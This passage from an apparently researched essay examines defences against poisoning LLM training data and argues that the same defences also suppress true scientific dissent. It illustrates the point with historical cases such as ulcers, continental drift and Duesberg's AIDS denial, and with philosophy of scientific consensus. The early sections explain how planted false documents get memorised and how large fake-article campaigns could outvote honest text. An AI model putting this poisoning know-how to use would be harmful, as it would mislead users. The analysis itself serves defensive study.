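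Jagielski and colleagues describe limits to their result. Real models do not always decide group by group, and even when the planted examples were twice as numerous as the target group, no group's accuracy fell to zero. A language model can also draw on related subjects, such as a drug's chemistry, though Krestnikov's experiments suggest this may help less than one would hope.

The theorem is also limited to defences without human input. The researchers suggest a validation set, a separate collection of examples that people have carefully labelled, as a possible solution. If a newly trained model does badly on one group in that set, the developer has reason to suspect an attack. This requires information from outside the corpus, and somebody has to guess which groups an attacker might target and label examples from each.

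Labelling is easy for capital cities, but annotators would have to settle the scientific dispute before they could label anything about the disease that four papers attribute to an infection. Most would probably follow the textbooks, and a model that had learned the infection theory would then look like a poisoned one.

### Why a model needs its rare examples

Removing whatever is rare for the sake of safety reduces a model's accuracy as well as the corpus's coverage. Vitaly Feldman explains why in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that a few types of example are common and a great many are rare. Each rare type hardly matters by itself, but together they can make up a sizeable share of the inputs a model receives in use.

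Suppose that 10,000 obscure subjects each account for one in every 100,000 questions that users ask. Together they account for 10% of all questions. In a training set of 100,000 examples, about 3,700 of these subjects will appear exactly once. A model can learn the answer for such a subject only by memorising its single example, since no other example repeats it. The part of Feldman's result that covers subjects seen once is

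expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen subjects the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency, among future questions, of a subject that appeared once in training. In this example it is 1/100,000, so a model that got all 3,700 wrong would have an error rate about 3.7 percentage points above the minimum.

Some lone examples belong to subjects that will come up again and others do not, but the model cannot distinguish them in advance. Memorising an example that never comes up again does little harm as long as it isn't poisoned, because hardly anybody will ask about it. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Removing the examples that a classifier had memorised lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

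An attacker plants a single false document on a subject they expect someone to ask about, and a model that memorises rare truths will memorise the planted falsehood too. Jagielski and colleagues based their theorem on a simplified version of Feldman's model, so the structure that makes memorisation useful also makes the attack possible.

Feldman's argument gives a stronger reason to keep documents on rare subjects than to keep documents that give rare answers to common questions. If thousands of documents attribute a disease to stress and four attribute it to infection, memorising the four will not improve a model's score on "What causes this disease?" as long as the expected answer is stress. It will improve the model's answer to "What do the doctors who blame an infection argue?", because that question is about a rare subject. A developer who wants to keep dissent therefore needs to test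 models on questions about what dissenters argue.

### Voting across partitions

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021) offers a defence with a mathematical guarantee. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many partitions. A separate classifier trains on each partition, and the system outputs the answer with the most votes. A planted example enters only one partition, so it can change only one classifier's vote.

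Suppose there are 1,000 partitions, and the leading answer has 900 votes and the runner-up 100. Each planted example can move at most one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. An attacker with 399 examples therefore cannot overturn the result, whatever the examples contain. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for at least half of their test images against more than 500 planted images in a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine in a harder set of photographs.

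The guarantee also works against dissent. If 250 documents contain a claim that contradicts the standard account, they reach at most 250 of the 1,000 partitions, or about 221 with random assignment, because some partitions would receive more than one. At least 750 classifiers are trained without the claim and vote for the standard answer, so the claim is outvoted whether it is true or false.

The four papers on the infection would get at most four votes. The two thousand fake drug articles, assigned at random, would reach about 865 partitions. If the corpus had few honest pages about that drug, the fake articles could determine the result in most of those partitions, and therefore the overall vote. The method defends well against small attacks, but it excludes small honest groups more reliably than it stops a large campaign.

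This defence is designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and is not standard in pretraining. A language model generates open-ended text, and splitting a corpus a thousand ways would leave each model with a thousandth of the data. Even on photographs, Levine and Feizi's system was about 70% accurate when the training set was divided into 50 parts, while ordinary classifiers exceed 90%.

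Similar voting is more practical when a chatbot searches the web. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), Chong Xiang and colleagues had a model answer separately from each retrieved page before combining the answers. This limits the influence of one malicious page, but it is also likely to remove a finding that only one of ten pages reports.

### Checking claims against a reference

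A filter can compare claims with a trusted reference instead of counting documents. Alber and colleagues, who ran the vaccine experiment described above, built such a check using a biomedical knowledge graph. This is a database that stores medical facts as relationships between pairs of terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program extracts the medical relationships from a model's answer and looks for each one in the graph. If any are missing, it flags the answer as possible misinformation.

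The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in the test. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in five alarms was false.

Alber and colleagues screened a model's answers. A false alarm at that stage affects a single reply, and the user can still check other sources. A developer could run the same check on training documents, but a false alarm would then remove a document before the model learns anything from it.

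This check treats any relationship missing from the graph as suspect, so it flags every true finding that the graph does not yet contain. Better software for extracting claims would not change this. A graph built from 1984 textbooks would have linked stomach ulcers to acid, stress and diet, but not to a bacterium. The check would have flagged Marshall and Warren's papers for the same reason it would flag the invented link between a blood-pressure drug and hearing loss.

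Flagging only claims that the reference contradicts, and letting through claims it doesn't mention, would help some dissenters but also the poisoner. Medical databases list a drug's known side effects but seldom list the harms it does not cause, so an invented side effect is usually missing from the reference, not contradicted by it. This filter would admit all two thousand drug articles.

### When the reference changes

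A reference can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, long told readers of its website that vaccines do not cause autism. Good Morning America quotes the earlier wording, which cited studies showing "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The agency replaced it on 19 November 2025, as The Transmitter reported in *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC calls its old message "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism.

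The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the CDC's rewritten autism page cited no new research. Debra Houry, a former senior CDC official, told the newspaper that none of the several CDC scientists she had spoken to knew about the change. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the CDC as health secretary, has long claimed that there is a link between vaccines and autism. Powers Health's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) cites dozens of studies over three decades that found no evidence of a link, including a 2019 Danish study of the country's entire child population.

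The new page relies on an impossible standard of proof. No study can rule out effects of every size, so nobody could call any medicine safe by this standard. For some infant vaccines, the CDC quotes expert reviews that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, it acknowledges that reviews found no association, with "a high strength of evidence", but criticises the underlying studies. Someone who read only the page's key points would miss this difference in evidence between the vaccines, and a program that extracts claims from those points might miss it too.

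In October 2025, a filter that used this page as its reference would have flagged articles claiming that vaccines cause autism. In December, with the same settings, it could have accepted those articles and flagged the ones that deny a link.

It could also have produced contradictory results. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed on the page, with a note that it remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of a Senate committee. At the time of the rewrite, according to Powers Health, other pages from the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still included statements that vaccines were not linked to autism.

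In July 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), the agency replaced the note about Cassidy on its page with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but left the rest of the page unchanged. In August, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

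Freezing the reference in 2024 would have avoided the problem, but a reference frozen in 1984 would still reject the bacterial explanation of ulcers. Using several references is probably better. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed in December 2025 that the evidence shows no causal link between vaccines and autism. A filter that compared the committee's position with the CDC's would have exposed the disagreement, and a person could then have looked into the reason. This works only if the agencies reach their conclusions independently, since agencies that copy one another will also copy mistakes.

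### What audits of real filters have measured

Most developers do not publish the text they remove, so outside researchers have to rebuild the filters and run them on public data. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They counted the mentions of named people that each filter removed, grouped by the person's gender and Western or post-colonial origin. Four of the filters appear below.

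| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as the good examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages popular on Reddit as the good examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

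The filters against harmful text removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, partly because the banned words that matched most often were sexual, and the most common occupation among Western women in flagged sentences was pornographic actor. The quality classifiers removed far more text and affected mentions of men more.

The quality classifier trained on pages popular on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A second toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier had flagged. Whether a document stays in the corpus therefore depends heavily on which filter the developer chooses.

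An older audit examined the pages removed from C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 web crawl. One of their filters, meant to remove obscenity, deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by content. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The filter also removed about 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6% of those in white-aligned English.

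These audits show that filters remove legitimate text unevenly, in patterns that can surprise the people who built them. But the audits measure removal by group of people, dialect and topic. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a pretraining filter that compares papers supporting a scientific consensus with papers challenging it. The claim that filters remove scientific dissent therefore rests on the theorem, on how the defences work and on analogy with these audits, and how often it happens is unknown.

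Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could collect papers that contradicted the consensus of their day, including some whose claims experts later accepted and some whose claims failed. They could then match each with a conventional paper from the same journal and year, run both through the filters developers use, and compare removal rates. Hindsight would be hard to exclude. Recent text describes bacteria as a cause of ulcers, so a classifier trained on it may keep Marshall and Warren's papers even if an equivalent filter would have removed them in 1984. To measure how filters treat dissent before anyone knows whether it is right, researchers would need classifiers and references built only from text that existed when each paper appeared.

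## How often dissent from scientific consensus has proved right

The harm from removing dissenting papers depends on how often dissenters turn out to be right. Some famous dissenters were right and others were badly wrong, and it was often hard to tell early on which were which. Estimating from such cases how often dissenters are right is even harder.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

The idea that bacteria cause ulcers is much older than the evidence that established it. Researchers found bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, and several later tried to prove that the bacteria caused the disease. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) recount these failed attempts in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. Edward Rosenow, the best known of the early researchers, blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses, and recommended removing the infected tissue.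 Others could not reproduce his results, and the theory had lost its support by about 1940.

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, as two other researchers had pointed out in a paper he cited. According to *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, many histories treat Palmer's study as the turning point against the bacterial hypothesis. But when Radomski and colleagues searched the English-language literature of the preceding decade, they found that researchers had already largely abandoned the hypothesis. Doctors had reason to concentrate on acid because treatments that reduced it helped patients.

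Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and Barry Marshall later joined the work. American Medical News (2005) dates their discovery to 1982, when the standard explanation for ulcers was stress and lifestyle. In 1984, Warren and Marshall reported in *The Lancet* that 58 of 100 patients had the bacteria, including all 13 with an ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. This association did not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, since they might have settled in tissue that was already damaged.

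Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria. He developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, so the experiment could not show that antibiotics cure ulcers, although *The Bacteria and "The Guinea Pig Doctor"* (American Museum of Natural History) presents it as proof that they do. Better evidence came in 1988, from a trial in which Marshall and colleagues followed 100 ulcer patients for a year after treatment. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, ulcers returned in 84% of those who still had the bacteria but only 21% of those who no longer did. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics. The Nobel Assembly (2005) later called the discovery "remarkable and unexpected".

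In 1930, a filter that removed papers attributing ulcers to bacteria would mostly have removed mistakes, along with some harmful surgical advice. In 1984, the same filter would have removed Marshall and Warren's paper, although a filter that accepted papers from leading medical journals would have kept it.

### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. His evidence included matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient glaciers in countries that are now hot. Most of it was sound, but his explanation of the movement was not. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, which the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by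 tens of metres a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres.

Most American and British geologists rejected drift for the next four decades. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) report in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss drift as hopeless, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Some opponents also exaggerated their opposition, including an American geologist who later admitted to sounding more hard-line than he was because he enjoyed needling the other side.

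The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes that surveys had found there. New rock forms at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and moves outwards on both sides. Because the field reverses from time to time, matching stripes form on either side of the ridge. The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper that year. Most geologists accepted moving continents by the end of the 1960s, and satellites later measured the movement directly.

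A filter based on American textbooks of 1930 would probably have rejected Wegener's book, while one based on South African geology might have kept it. Neither could have assessed Morley's paper, because no journal had published it. Checking Wegener's claims one by one would not have helped much either, because he was right that the continents had moved but wrong about the cause and the speed.

### Airborne spread of COVID-19

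On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." The WHO held that the virus spread mainly on contaminated surfaces and in droplets, which soon fall to the ground. Against that kind of spread, people needed to keep their distance and wash their hands, but if the virus also floated in much smaller particles called aerosols, they needed ventilation and better masks as well.

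Some evidence for aerosol spread already existed. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Washington State had rehearsed for two and a half hours. Investigators identified 53 confirmed or probable cases of COVID-19 among them and suspected that singing had spread the virus through the air, though the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO said within days that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. At the end of April 2021, it changed its public guidance to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols.

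This was a reversal of an official position more than of a scientific consensus. Many specialists in hospital infection control favoured the droplet account, but many aerosol scientists never accepted it, so the majority view depended on the field.

In April 2020, a filter that used WHO guidance as its reference would have flagged papers arguing for airborne spread of COVID-19. Similar filters were used on posts and videos, not training data. From May 2020, YouTube's rules banned medical claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the WHO. Most of the material these rules targeted was false, such as the claim that mobile phone masts caused the disease.

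Medical authorities took about ten years to adopt Marshall and Warren's explanation of ulcers, geologists took more than fifty to accept continental drift, and the WHO took a little over one to revise its advice. Because these times vary so much, a developer cannot handle dissent by holding a paper back for a fixed period and then admitting it if experts have accepted its claims.

### Dissent that failed

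Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless. He attributed AIDS to recreational drugs, and later also to the medicine AZT. If he had been right, drug users without HIV should have developed AIDS too. In a study of San Francisco men published in 1993, some men with HIV developed AIDS, but none without it did, however heavily they used drugs. From 1996, combinations of medicines that suppress HIV sharply reduced AIDS deaths.

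In 2000, South African president Thabo Mbeki appointed Duesberg to an advisory panel on AIDS. Harvard researchers later estimated that the government's delay in providing HIV medicines led to more than 330,000 deaths.

Cold fusion failed much faster. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode released more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They attributed the heat to nuclear fusion, which physicists thought impossible at room temperature. Fusion on that scale should have produced dangerous radiation, but the experiment had not. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks, and most found nothing. By November a US government panel had concluded that there was no convincing evidence of cold fusion. A team funded by Google tried again and reported in 2019 that it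 had found none either.

Andrew Wakefield's case involved fraud. In 1998 he and his co-authors published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children, suggesting a possible link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link. The journalist Brian Deer discovered that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had paid Wakefield, and that the paper misreported the children's medical histories. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

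| Claim | Who made it | Where it first appeared | What later tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria cause ulcers | A hospital pathologist and a trainee doctor | *The Lancet*, 1983–84 | Treating the infection prevented most relapses |
| Continents move | A meteorologist | Lectures and German journals, 1912 | Sea-floor and satellite measurements confirmed it |
| HIV does not cause AIDS | A member of the US National Academy of Sciences | *Cancer Research*, 1987 | AIDS followed HIV infection, not drug use |
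| Fusion occurs at room temperature | Two established chemists | A press conference, then a chemistry journal, 1989 | Most laboratories could not reproduce it |
| The vaccine may cause autism | A hospital doctor and co-authors | *The Lancet*, 1998 | Large studies found no link, and the data were false |

A filter that ranked authors by reputation would have put Duesberg above Marshall, and one that ranked journals would have treated Marshall and Wakefield alike. Later tests distinguished the correct claims from the false ones well, but nobody had those results when the papers came out.

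### Why famous cases give no rate

Any list of well-known dissenters is a poor sample of dissenters in general. People remember Wegener because he was right, and Duesberg because his mistake became a public disaster. Hardly anyone remembers a dissenter whose theory failed without doing much harm. Such a list can't show how often dissent proves right, because that rate depends on the total number of dissenting claims, including the forgotten ones.

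The distortion can be very large. Suppose that a share r of dissenting claims are right, and that historians remember a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

share of remembered dissenters who were right = r × a ÷ [r × a + (1 − r) × b]

If 1% of dissenting claims are right, and historians remember half of those but only 1% of the failures, then 34% of the remembered claims are right. If historians remember only one failure in a thousand, that share rises to 83%. Someone who had read only the histories would therefore greatly overestimate how often dissenters are right.

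A proper count would begin with a list of dissenting papers chosen without regard to whether they proved right, such as every paper from 1975 that contradicted the standard textbooks in its field. Researchers would then find out what became of each claim. No one seems to have done this across science.

Any estimate of how often dissent proves right also depends on what is counted. The bacterial theory of ulcers is one success if we count it as a single idea, but many failures followed by a success if we count each paper separately, because different people blamed different bacteria. A filter classifies individual documents, so counting papers is more relevant, and it gives dissenters a much lower success rate.

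### What counts of medical reversals measure

The best available counts come from medicine, where researchers often run trials of treatments that doctors already use. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) looked for medical reversals, which are established practices that prove no better in a randomised trial than an earlier or less intensive alternative. The review covered two leading journals from 2003 to 2017 and a third from 2011 to 2017.

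| Step | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials of a medical practice | 3,017 |
| Trials of practices still new | 1,373 |
| Trials of established practices | 1,644 |
| Established practices with positive or inconclusive results | 1,229 |
| Apparent reversals | 415 |
| Apparent reversals that a later review of the evidence refuted | 19 |
| Reversals in the final count | 396 |

The 396 reversals are 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. They are 13% of all the trials, but that comparison is less fair because a trial of a new treatment cannot count as a reversal. Systematic reviews, which combine the results of several trials, had confirmed 209 of the reversals, or about 13% of the trials of established practices. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

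The 24% figure does not mean that a quarter of medical practice is useless, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside trials, even if it was not widespread. An earlier review by some of the same researchers covered a single journal from 2001 to 2010 and found 146 reversals among 363 articles on established practices, or 40%. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the choice of journals and definitions.

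A medical practice can also fail without overturning the science behind it. The drug bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels, which raised hopes that it would prolong the lives of patients with advanced breast cancer. American regulators approved it for that use in 2008 under an accelerated procedure, which allows approval before the evidence is complete. They withdrew the approval in 2011, after later trials found that it did not help patients live longer. The trials did not refute the drug's effect on the signal, and doctors still use it against other cancers.

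A reversal also does not show that any particular dissenter was right. Radomski and colleagues describe Franz Alexander's 1934 theory that ulcers came from suppressed desires, such as a wish to be fed. The success of the bacterial explanation did not support Alexander's theory. If several rivals to a standard view are mutually exclusive, at most one of them can be right. If the standard view has a 10% chance of being wrong and there are eight such rivals, their average chance of being right cannot exceed 1.25%.

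Thierry Poynard and colleagues came closer to counting claims in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002). They took 474 conclusions from articles on hepatitis and cirrhosis published between 1945 and 1999, and judged that by 2000, 60% were still true, 19% were obsolete and 21% were false. But these were the conclusions of individual articles, and many had probably never been a consensus, so the study measures how quickly published findings become outdated and provides little evidence of how often dissenters are right.

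### Vickers's 95% criterion

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes that a scientific claim will last as long as science does if it meets two conditions. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. According to Vickers, no claim that met both conditions has ever been overturned.

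The criterion relies on what experts conclude from the evidence, so applying it does not require assessing the evidence itself, which is usually too extensive and specialised for any one person to assess. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that does not meet it may still be true.

None of the three reversals above clearly contradicts Vickers. Geologists' views on continental drift varied by country, and disease specialists disagreed with aerosol scientists about COVID-19. Ulcer researchers had a range of theories, many combining several causes. The belief that bacteria could not live in a healthy stomach may have come closest to meeting Vickers's criterion, but nobody surveyed doctors about it. "HIV causes AIDS" almost certainly meets the criterion today.

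Whether a paper dissents from consensus depends on how the consensus claim is worded. Vickers's *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to three reviewers, treats "smoking causes cancer" as an established fact even though many details of the mechanism remain open. A paper that proposes a new mechanism does not dispute that fact, but a filter that compared whole topics with a list of facts might still treat it as dissent. The criterion is also of little help in the social sciences. In *When is a Fact a Fact?*, a conversation with Bacevic, Vickers says that these fields rarely reach such strong agreement.

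Vickers and colleagues have built an international network for surveying scientists' opinions. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how far they agreed that science had shown, beyond reasonable doubt, that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9%, which is high for this kind of survey.

Only 93.2% of respondents agreed, so by this measure one of the best-supported claims in modern medicine falls short of 95%. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain this, because 93.5% of physicists agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some respondents object on principle to calling anything beyond doubt. One respondent explained that a virus triggered the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses were causes too. Others may have been careless or mischievous, and "Strongly disagree" was the first option.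 When a few per cent of answers may have nothing to do with the claim, a survey can't reliably distinguish 93% agreement from 96%.

### Testing the criterion against the past

The critics mainly object to the historical record Vickers relies on. Nobody surveyed the world's geologists in 1930 or its gastroenterologists in 1970, so historians have to infer the level of agreement from textbooks, conferences and journals, which favour the views of whoever controlled them. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) notes that even today, a committee or gatekeeper usually declares the scientific consensus without anyone measuring the opinion of the whole field.

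Diversity is even harder to measure. In reviews of Vickers's book, *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Nicola Mößner asked when a community is diverse enough, and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argued that the reasoning is circular, because recognising lasting facts requires a sufficiently diverse community, but judging how much diversity is sufficient requires knowing which communities produced lasting facts. María del Rosario Martínez-Ordaz and Dubián Cañas assessed the proposal again in 2025.

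Vickers replies that some facts can be confirmed without checking how many scientists agree. Satellites show that continents move, for example, so scientists can use that case to learn how much diversity a trustworthy consensus needs. This answers the strict charge of circularity, but still leaves much to judgement.

Nineteenth-century physics is an apparent counterexample, since physicists were confident in theories that relativity and quantum mechanics later replaced. Vickers excludes it because the community consisted almost entirely of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He argues that he is free to set a strict standard because he claims only that whatever meets it will last. That is logically sound, but most scientific communities before the later twentieth century would also fail this standard. The record of "no claim ever overturned" then covers perhaps the last fifty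 or sixty years, only slightly longer than continental drift took to win acceptance.

The strength of the record also depends on how many claims it covers. If n independent claims met the criterion and none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). Vickers's book lists 30 facts as examples, which would allow a failure rate of up to 10%. Thousands of claims may meet the criterion, which would lower the limit to a tenth of a per cent or less. But nobody has compiled them, and a fair test would need a list drawn up before anyone knew which claims had survived.

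Mario Alai also objects, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, that if scientists can reach 95% agreement for social reasons, such as pressure to conform, the survival of past agreements gives little assurance about future ones. Alai therefore looks for evidence that would justify the agreement, and finds it in risky predictions. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to predict the position of the then-unknown planet Neptune to within one degree. A random guess would have come that close only once in 180 tries, so Alai puts the probability that the relevant parts of the theory were true at 179 in 180.

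That last step ignores failed predictions. If scientists made a thousand such predictions from false theories, five or six would succeed by luck, so one success is weak evidence unless we know how many attempts failed. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who predicted Neptune, later used the same theory to predict a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists. Still, a consensus that has passed many risky tests is a better guide than one that has only lasted a long time. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, makes a related point in an editorial that Hawks discusses in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*. Thorp argues that the public mistakes scientific consensus for the result of an opinion poll, when it is a process in which evidence accumulates and converges.

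Filtering training data by agreement with the scientific consensus could also make that consensus a less reliable criterion. *Measuring social consensus* warns that a consensus can become self-sustaining when gatekeepers judge new evidence by whether it fits the existing view. If scientists increasingly learn about their fields through language models trained on text filtered for agreement, some may never come across the objections, and agreement could then pass 95% without any new evidence.

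### Facebook and the claim that COVID-19 was man-made

Facebook treated the origin of COVID-19 as settled when it was still an open question. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, it added the claim that the disease was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. On 26 May it announced that it would stop removing the claim, in light of continuing investigations into the origin.

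Little new evidence about the virus had appeared in those fifteen weeks; mainly, respected people had begun to express doubt in public. On 14 May, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* saying that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable. On the day of Facebook's announcement, President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate further and report within 90 days.

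Facebook's change of policy did not show that the virus was man-made. "Man-made" suggests that somebody engineered it, and most American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that this was probably not so. But a natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory studying it. Posts about the two possibilities use much of the same vocabulary, so a rule against claims of engineering was likely to block posts about a laboratory escape as well.

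The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. The FBI and the US Department of Energy had already leaned towards a laboratory accident, while several other American agencies favoured a natural origin. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group concluded that most of the available evidence suggested that the virus had passed from animals to people. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the information it had asked for. In a survey published in 2024, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists put the probability of a natural origin at 77% on average. They clearly favoured a natural origin, but were far from the near-unanimity that Vickers requires.

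Facebook could change its rule in a day, and new posts making the claim then stayed up. A developer who had removed papers on a possible laboratory origin from a training corpus in March 2021 would have had to put them back and train a new model. Until then, the models in use would have learned only one side of an open question.

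## How philosophers separate honest dissent from manufactured doubt

Curators, the people who choose what goes into a training corpus, usually have to decide whether to include a dissenting paper years before anyone knows whether its claim is right. Philosophers of science have looked for earlier signs that distinguish useful dissent from harmful dissent. Some study how a research community gains from disagreement even when the dissenters are wrong. Others study campaigns that used disagreement to delay action against a known harm, and try to identify exactly what was wrong with those campaigns.

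### Reasons to keep dissent that is probably false

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion is harmful whether or not the opinion is true. If it is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly true, as Wegener's theory was, they lose whatever it could add to the accepted view. If it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the truth and come to hold it as a prejudice.

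The last argument applies fairly directly to language models. A model trained without Duesberg's papers would probably still answer that HIV causes AIDS, but it would have less information to use in responding to a user who repeated one of his arguments. But Mill was writing about law and social pressure, and a developer who leaves a paper out of a corpus does not stop anyone from publishing it.

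Mill's principles may even justify some limits on research. *Two Millian Arguments* discusses the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument for such limits. Kitcher holds that Mill cared most about people's freedom to live as they choose, and that biased research in certain fields threatens that freedom for disadvantaged groups. The article compares this with Helen Longino's reading of Mill, in which a community finds and corrects its biases through free criticism.

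Longino does not think that disagreement is useful automatically. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she sets four conditions for criticism to improve a community's knowledge:

- **Venues:** there are public places, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticise research.
- **Uptake:** people respond to criticism and change their views when it succeeds.
- **Shared standards:** critics and defenders appeal to some of the same publicly known standards.
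- **Tempered equality:** arguments count on their merits, whatever the power of the person making them, though people may differ in expertise.

Uptake looks like the most useful of these to a curator, because it leaves a written record. Marshall's team responded to its critics with a treatment trial, whereas Duesberg kept to his theory after the San Francisco study. But Duesberg also answered critics at length, so someone has to judge whether a reply addresses a criticism or only repeats the original claim. Miller raises this difficulty about Longino's account in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), and asks when a community may stop replying.

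Bad dissent can also prevent a community from meeting Longino's conditions. Nash (2019), in *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent*, describes an astrophysicist who receives so many emails claiming to have found errors in Einstein's equations that he files them away, mostly unread. If one of them contained a good objection, the others would hide it.

### Zollman's model of premature agreement

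In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show how a community can benefit when some members stick with an unpopular option. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a version of his model, which works as follows with one typical choice of numbers.

1. Doctors know that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is new and succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. It is in fact the better treatment, at 55%, but nobody knows this.
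2. Each scientist starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how probable they think it is that B is better.
3. Scientists with a credence above 0.5 give B to ten patients. The others use A, and so learn nothing new about B.
4. Scientists share their results with everyone they are connected to, and all of them update their credences by Bayes' rule.
5. The process repeats until everyone has given up on B or everyone is at least 99% sure that it is better.

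The update in the fourth step is easiest to write in odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence:

new odds = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures)

Suppose that four of ten scientists favour B, with credences between 0.6 and 0.7. Their trials of B produce three, three, five and six successes, for a total of 17 successes and 23 failures. Even though B is the better option, results at least this bad occur about 8% of the time. If all ten scientists see all the results, each one's odds that B is better fall to 30% of their previous value, and even the scientist who began at 0.7 drops to 0.41. Nobody uses B again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

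Now suppose the ten scientists form a ring, and each hears only from the two on either side. If the scientist with six successes has two neighbours who use A, that scientist sees only six successes and four failures, becomes more confident in B and carries on using it. Later trials will probably favour B, and the evidence then spreads around the ring. Zollman calls this temporary variety of opinion "transient diversity".

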